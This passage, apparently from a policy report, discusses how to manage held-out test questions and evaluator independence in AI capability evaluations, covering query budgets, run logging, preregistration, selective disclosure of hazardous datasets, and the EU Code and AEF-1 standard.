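The suggested split also suits large tests better than small ones. On the VCT, it would leave only 64 to 97 questions for the final run, with a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, though, and says the number of questions usually matters more. The earlier example budget roughly reverses the split, keeping two-thirds of its questions secret.

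Evaluators should keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. The labels would make a query budget much easier to audit. But the logs contain the questions and the model's answers, so a custodian has to protect them as carefully as the test itself.

The guidance describes preregistration as best practice. This means approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before starting work with the model, which would make it harder for an evaluator to choose whichever prompt gave a convenient score. The guidance also recommends cutting off internet access where a test does not need it, and scanning transcripts for cheating. It is less useful for long cyber tasks because it mostly leaves the special problems of agent tests to other documents.

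The network advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible, but to withhold biological, chemical and cyber datasets that could help attackers or contaminate future models. UK AISI summarises this exception as "selective disclosure". The US framework keeps the method secret as well.

The network's guidance has no section on evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations.

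The EU Code also counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control its conclusions. The Code mentions contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies as safeguards. A fee for one test would probably not make an evaluator financially dependent, but regular licence income from a handful of developers might. In that case, a custodian such as SecureBio could keep the questions and let another organisation run the test.

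An independent evaluator can still leak test questions. The Code requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security and to protect developers' commercial secrets. It has no equivalent rule for questions borrowed from a custodian, so the custodian has to put one in its own contract.
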